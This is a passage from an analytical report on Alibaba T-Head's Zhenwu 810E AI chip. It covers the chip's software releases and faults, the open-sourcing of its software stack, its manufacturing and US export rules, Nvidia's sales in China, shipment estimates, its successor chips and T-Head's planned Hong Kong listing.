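This is why Alibaba Cloud recommends an INT8 version of R1 on the 810E in its notes for SDK 1.5.3. A new version of vLLM had started to reserve less space for the cache, and BF16 left so little memory to spare that even a small reduction meant fewer simultaneous users. The INT8 version also halves the data the chip has to read for each token and lets it use its faster 8-bit arithmetic. It would even fit in an eight-card server, though with only 12 GB left per card. Converting to INT8 involves some rounding of the parameters, and the recommendation does not include any measurement of how this affects R1's answers.

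The H20 saves the same memory without conversion, because it can run R1 in its original FP8. The 810E almost certainly cannot do FP8 arithmetic natively. The SDK notes leave FP8 out of the formats for the matrix instructions and describe vLLM's FP8 mode as slow and not adapted to the PPU. T-Head's version of DeepGEMM, a matrix library that DeepSeek originally wrote for FP8, supports BF16 and INT8 instead. The PPU can save memory by loading R1's FP8 parameters and doing the arithmetic in 16-bit, but Alibaba Cloud found this only about as fast as BF16.

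### The software in 2025

The release notes are undated, but the third-party software they support places most of them in the first half of 2025. The notes for version 1.5.1, for example, describe vLLM 0.8.5 as recently released, and it came out at the end of April 2025. The dates below are estimated this way.

| SDK version | Approximate date | Main additions | Faults still open |
|---|---|---|---|
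| 1.4.2 | February 2025 | Better support for DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Wrong results in some FP32 matrix multiplications |
| 1.4.3 | March 2025 | Faster DeepSeek inference | The same FP32 fault |
| 1.5.1 | May 2025 | Qwen3, Llama 4, INT8 DeepSeek models in vLLM | Newest vLLM and SGLang not fully tested |
| 1.5.2 | June 2025 | INT8 DeepSeek models in SGLang | Random hangs between servers, cause unknown |
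| 1.5.3 | Summer 2025 | Fix for a random hang between servers | Wrong answers through one SGLang interface |

Version 1.4.3 raised average throughput on DeepSeek V3 and R1 by 27.69% over version 1.4.2 on a single server, and cut the average time per output token by 29.99%. The hardware had not changed, so the earlier software must have left at least a fifth of the attainable throughput unused. These gains mean that a benchmark from early 2025 would have become outdated within weeks. Alibaba Cloud published only the percentages, not the number of tokens per second, so these figures cannot be used to compare the PPU with an H20.

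The FP32 fault was potentially the most serious because a program that multiplies incorrectly may keep running with bad numbers, without a crash to alert the user. The error occurred only in rare cases and affected FP32, a 32-bit format that programs use where they need more precision. The fault appears in the lists for versions 1.4.1, 1.4.2 and 1.4.3, each time with a promise of a fix in the next release, but not in the list for version 1.5.

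The hangs affected DeepEP, a library for models like R1 that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. When the experts are on different servers, the cards exchange tokens constantly. In version 1.5.2, jobs with more than 16,000 tokens could hang at random on one of DeepEP's two network paths, and T-Head had not found the cause. Version 1.5.3 fixed a random hang on that path, probably the same one. The notes for both 1.4 and 1.5 also list a separate risk of deadlock when several groups of cards communicate at once.

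Upgrading could also break working programs. T-Head renamed some instructions and compiler options in version 1.5. When it tested six common packages across the old and new versions, all six failed, as it had expected. Customers therefore had to replace the whole set of software together.

Nvidia's release notes list faults too, and a long list can reflect thorough testing. Still, in mid-2025 popular models ran well on the PPU only after T-Head had adapted each new version of the serving software. Work on the PPU's software had been going on for years. A sample screen in Alibaba Cloud's *设备管理工具PPU-SMI (v2.1)* shows a version of the monitoring tool built in September 2022. The manual also shows that the software has since reached version 2.1, so the faults of 2025 are a poor guide to its condition in late 2026.

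### The open-sourcing of 2026

Chen (2026) reported in *From Single Cards to Full Systems* that T-Head announced on 18 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, that it was open-sourcing the software described above as T-Head SAIL. Alibaba Cloud's guide to loading training data, *DALI (v1.5)*, already uses the name SAIL SDK for this software.

Reports differed on how much T-Head had released. 快科技 wrote that the release covered the complete code, from drivers to tools. Yang Xiangfei (2026), in *平头哥开源AI软件栈T-Head SAIL 已全面兼容主流AI生态*, wrote that developers could download the SDK, the kernel driver, the analysis and debugging tools, and documentation that day. A program can be available to download without its source code being public, and QbitAI's September account shows that much of the code was still to come.

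By then T-Head had open-sourced its versions of PyTorch, the kernel-writing tool Triton, DeepGEMM and FlashAttention, and sailify, a tool for converting existing source code. It was still preparing to open-source PCCL, DeepEP, its versions of TensorFlow and JAX, its own inference engine, and the debugging and monitoring tools. The communication software, where several of the faults of 2025 had occurred, was therefore not yet open. QbitAI does not list the compiler or the HGGC runtime in either group. Neither the July reports nor QbitAI's names a licence, which would determine whether other companies may modify the code and distribute their versions.

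The main benefit for customers is that they can use the open code and details of the chip's architecture to tune kernels themselves. Lu Shenghua, who heads T-Head's software ecosystem work, told QbitAI that some customers wanted faster kernels but did not want to reveal their algorithms to a chip supplier. The social media company Xiaohongshu has used the code to build an AI agent that moves its recommendation models to Zhenwu chips and optimises their kernels. T-Head also offers 39 models already converted for its chips on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, where users had downloaded them more than 348,000 times by September.

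Huawei had opened CANN, the software for its Ascend chips, in 2025, and Moore Threads has a similar strategy. The Next Web's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC* argues that all three companies are held back less by technical problems than by developers' habit of using CUDA. This seems only partly true for T-Head. Its developers can keep writing CUDA, so habit should hold them back less, but the 2025 release notes list many problems with speed and stability that T-Head had to solve one framework at a time.

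## Who makes the chip, and its role since Nvidia purchases were curbed

T-Head does not seem to have said which company manufactures the Zhenwu 810E, or on which process node. The node, such as 7 nm, is the generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. TrendForce relays a description of the chip's hardware and software as "fully self-developed", but that refers to the design. For manufacturing, T-Head depends on a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, has to follow US export rules because it relies on American technology. Washington can therefore stop TSMC from making the chip, but it has much less power over SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China.

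### Reports of a Chinese foundry

According to TrendForce, EE Times China reported after the CCTV broadcast that the chip is made on a domestic 7 nm process. Peddie repeats this and attributes the reported 40% saving on components to Alibaba. Using a Chinese foundry is unlikely to explain low costs, because SMIC makes 7 nm chips without the newest lithography machines. It therefore has to expose each wafer more times and loses more chips to defects. The older HBM2e memory is a more likely source of any saving.

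The Wall Street Journal's report of August 2025 is better evidence, because it came from people familiar with the chip. They said that a Chinese company made it, whereas TSMC had made an earlier Alibaba AI processor. But Alibaba was still testing that chip, which does not fit the 810E. Alibaba Cloud's release notes from early 2025 already describe a fix for slow communication in clusters of several 810E servers. (Alibaba probably added the product name to the notes later.)

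The chip in the Journal's report was therefore probably not the original 810E. It may have been the same design adapted for a Chinese foundry, which would have required a new layout and new tests. It may also have been the M890, the successor that T-Head announced nine months later, in which case the report is not evidence about the 810E. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens* describes the M890 as built on a node that Chinese foundries can produce, but cites no source for this.

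### What TSMC could legally make for T-Head

The 810E's early timeline is consistent with TSMC having made the chip at first. T-Head had finished its research and trials by early 2023. TSMC had already made T-Head's Yitian 710 server processor on its 5 nm node, according to TechPowerUp.

The US rules of October 2022 also bound foreign foundries, but they would not have stopped TSMC from making the 810E, because a chip had to meet two thresholds to be restricted and the 810E meets only one. Its links run at 700 GB a second, above the threshold of 600. The other threshold is a computing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the number format in bits. The 810E scores 1,904 (119 × 16) on the lower estimate of its speed and 3,200 on the higher.

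Under the October 2023 rules, whether such a chip needs US clearance depends on its score divided by its area in square millimetres. A 119-TFLOPS chip, which scores 1,904, needs clearance if the result is 3.2 or more, so T-Head could have avoided the rule by making the chip larger than 595 mm². A 200-TFLOPS chip, which scores 3,200, needs clearance at 1.6 or more, so it would have to be larger than 2,000 mm², more than twice the size of the largest single chip TSMC can print. TSMC could therefore have made a large 119-TFLOPS chip for T-Head in 2024 without US clearance, but not a 200-TFLOPS one.

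The US government closed this route in November 2024, when it ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7 nm or below, a month after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei accelerator. In January 2025 the Commerce Department began presuming that any advanced chip was restricted unless an approved designer or packaging company showed otherwise. The main test for a chip with HBM was whether it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, has 54 billion on 826 mm². At the same density, a 595 mm² chip would have about 39 billion.

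T-Head nevertheless shipped its cards in large numbers in 2025. It must have used chips made before the ban, found a Chinese foundry, or both. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a "die bank" of stockpiled TSMC chips sustained Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025. No similar report about T-Head has appeared. The evidence best fits TSMC having made the first 810Es and SMIC later ones, but this is an inference from dates and rules.

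### SMIC's yields and the supply of memory

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) lists low yields at advanced nodes and unstable HBM supply among the limits on Chinese suppliers. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It affects T-Head's costs more than its volume, because T-Head needs few wafers. About 75 chips of 700 mm² fit on a standard wafer. If 40% of them worked, the 265,000 cards that T-Head shipped in 2025 would have required about 8,800 wafers, or 740 a month. SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. Even with a 20% yield, T-Head would need little more than 3% of that capacity, though it has to compete with Huawei for it.

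Memory is harder to replace. In December 2024 the US barred exports of HBM to China, including the HBM2e that the 810E uses. Almost all HBM came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US. The main Chinese candidate to replace them, CXMT, had at most begun producing the older HBM2. If each card has six stacks, T-Head's 2025 shipments used about 1.6 million stacks. T-Head probably bought many of these before the ban, and that stock will run out.

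### What a teardown would settle

In a teardown, an analyst opens a chip's package, photographs the circuits and measures the spacing of the transistors and wires, which differs between foundries even at the same nominal node. TechInsights' *Moore Threads Chunxiao GPU TSMC N7 FinFET HKMG CMOS Process Digital Floorplan* identified TSMC's 7 nm process in a Chinese graphics chip this way. TechInsights also traced the processor of Huawei's Pura 70 phone to SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei launches another 7nm processor built by sanctioned Chinese fab SMIC*.

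A teardown of the 810E would reveal the foundry, the chip's area, and the maker and number of the memory stacks. The number of stacks would also narrow the estimate of memory bandwidth. If T-Head changed foundries, an analyst would need both an early card and a recent one. TechInsights could buy the Moore Threads card and the Huawei phone in shops, but most 810Es are in Alibaba's data centres. None of the coverage of the chip cites a teardown.

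### Nvidia's sales in China after October 2025

In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders. Local governments building computing centres that year were already under "implicit directives" to buy Chinese, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (2026).

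In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, with 141 GB of memory and a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOPS, compared with 148 TFLOPS for the H20 and about 119 for the 810E. The comparison with the H20 that made the PPU famous therefore lost some of its importance within three months.

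Nvidia and AMD applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

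Few Nvidia H200 chips reached the mainland, because Beijing withheld its own permission. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). That month, Chinese officials reportedly offered Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek limited purchases for training and asked them to favour Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

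By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, equivalent to about 90,000 H200s at about $27,000 each, and it sold less in the quarter before. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stock as sold, or the estimate is too high.

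On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. The US licences and the Chinese restrictions both remained in place. That month Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). Any company that had avoided importing Nvidia chips by renting them abroad now faced limits there too.

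### How many cards T-Head has shipped

The figures below, reported by Khaleej Times, are the research company IDC's estimates of accelerator card shipments in China in 2025. The shares are of all 4 million cards and add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Supplier | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head | about 265,000 | 7% |
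| AMD | about 160,000 | 4% |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | about 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | about 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese suppliers | about 341,000 | 9% |

T-Head was the second-largest Chinese supplier, with 16% of Chinese suppliers' shipments, but Nvidia shipped eight times as many cards as T-Head. Card counts also understate the gap in computing power. On the lower estimate of the 810E's speed, about 83,000 810Es would be needed to match the peak computing speed of 10,000 H200s.

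In May 2026 T-Head gave its own shipment total for the first time, 560,000 Zhenwu chips, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*. TrendForce dates the total to the day of the announcement, 20 May, while Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026) dates it to April. Subtracting IDC's figure for 2025 leaves 295,000 chips, which T-Head must have shipped before 2025 or in early 2026.

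If T-Head shipped nearly all of them in 2026, its annual rate would be 750,000 to 900,000, a remarkable rise. DIGITIMES forecast that all Chinese suppliers together would ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei, which leaves at most 1.06 million for the other suppliers. T-Head more likely shipped a good part of the 295,000 in 2024, the year its roadmap gives for the 810E.

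The sources may also count differently. DIGITIMES forecasts growth of 136%, so it must have counted only about 900,000 Chinese accelerators in 2025, a little over half of IDC's 1.65 million. IDC may have missed some cards that Alibaba installed in its own servers. The two totals for T-Head are compatible, but comparing them cannot establish how fast its shipments grew in early 2026.

### Internal use, outside demand and the shortage of Nvidia chips

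Alibaba has not published a split between its own use and sales to others. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that more than 60% of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud served external customers. SMM's *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026) cites Alibaba's financial report for more than 100,000 Zhenwu cards on its public cloud. Outside customers were using about 60,000 chips if Wu's share applies to those cards, or about 336,000 if nearly all 560,000 chips were in Alibaba Cloud. The largest known order from another company's data centre, China Unicom's 16,384 cards, is about 3% of the 560,000.

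"External" use is also a weaker sign of demand than a sale. Alibaba could count both companies that rent Zhenwu servers, and so have chosen or at least accepted the chip, and companies that query a Qwen model and may not know which chip runs it. XPeng is better evidence because it had to adapt its models to the chip when it moved its training work.

Alibaba's requests and orders suggest that it would buy far more Nvidia chips if it could. ServerNews reports that it asked Washington for permission to buy 950,000 chips, 1.7 times the number T-Head had shipped by May 2026. If the 75,000 it was allowed were all H200s, their combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic would exceed that of 560,000 810Es, using the lower estimate of the 810E's speed. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product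 that complies with US rules. The order was worth over $35 billion at list price.

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Customers would not pay so much if Chinese chips met their needs equally well.

The shortage therefore explains much of the chip's adoption by private companies, and Beijing's rules explain much of it in state-funded centres. T-Head began work on the chip in 2020, two years before the first US restrictions on Nvidia's AI chips, so neither explains why it exists. Lower costs or control over its own supply would have been reason enough for a cloud company of Alibaba's size to develop one. The restrictions turned an in-house project into a product for customers with few alternatives. Their demand is likely to last longer for inference,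 where Beijing wants Chinese chips and the 810E is closer to the H20, than for training.

### The M890 and the V900

T-Head announced the Zhenwu M890 on 20 May 2026 and the V900 on 22 September:

| | 810E | M890 | V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Card-to-card bandwidth | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| FP8 and FP4 arithmetic | almost certainly not | yes | yes |
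| T-Head's performance claim | – | 3 × 810E | 3 × M890 |
| Status in late 2026 | in use | in use | mass production due in early 2027 |

The M890 corrects two weaknesses of the 810E. It can run DeepSeek's FP8 models without conversion, and T-Head connects 128 of the chips through its own switch chips in what it calls a supernode, whereas the 810E's sixteen-card servers have to pass some messages through intermediate cards. A supernode has 18,432 GB of memory, twelve times as much as one of those servers. The systems are in large-scale commercial use and run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, according to *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026).

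For the V900, T-Head plans supernodes of more than 1,000 chips and clusters of up to 500,000. Mass production is now due about two quarters earlier than the third quarter of 2027, the date given for the chip in T-Head's May 2026 roadmap. Eddie Wu called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but nobody can check this yet because even a theoretical speed "remains elusive" (Downing, 2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*). A third chip, the J900, is due in the third quarter of 2028.

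On 20 August 2026, Eddie Wu said that T-Head's "second-generation" chip would begin tape-out (sending the finished layout to the foundry) and production in the second half of the year. He almost certainly meant the V900, which T-Head unveiled a month later. The term has caused some confusion because the M890 is the second chip in the series, but TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026) notes that M890 supernodes were already selling at scale. By this count, the 810E and M890 both belong to the first generation, which fits T-Head's promise of a significantly upgraded architecture for the V900.

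### T-Head's planned listing

Alibaba announced on 10 November 2026 that T-Head had applied confidentially on 11 September to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. T-Head will remain an Alibaba subsidiary. The exchange has agreed to the spin-off, but its listing committee must still approve the offering, and T-Head must complete a filing with China's securities regulator (袁, 2026, *阿里全资子公司平头哥拟赴港独立上市*). The size and date of the offering are undecided. Alibaba's shareholders will have no guaranteed right to buy T-Head shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alibaba wins waiver from giving shareholders guaranteed chip unit IPO shares*).

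T-Head has not yet published its accounts. Hong Kong prospectuses normally give the shares of revenue from a company's largest customers and of purchases from its largest suppliers, though often without naming them. T-Head's prospectus should therefore show how much of its revenue comes from Alibaba, and it may give the first official indication of who makes its chips.
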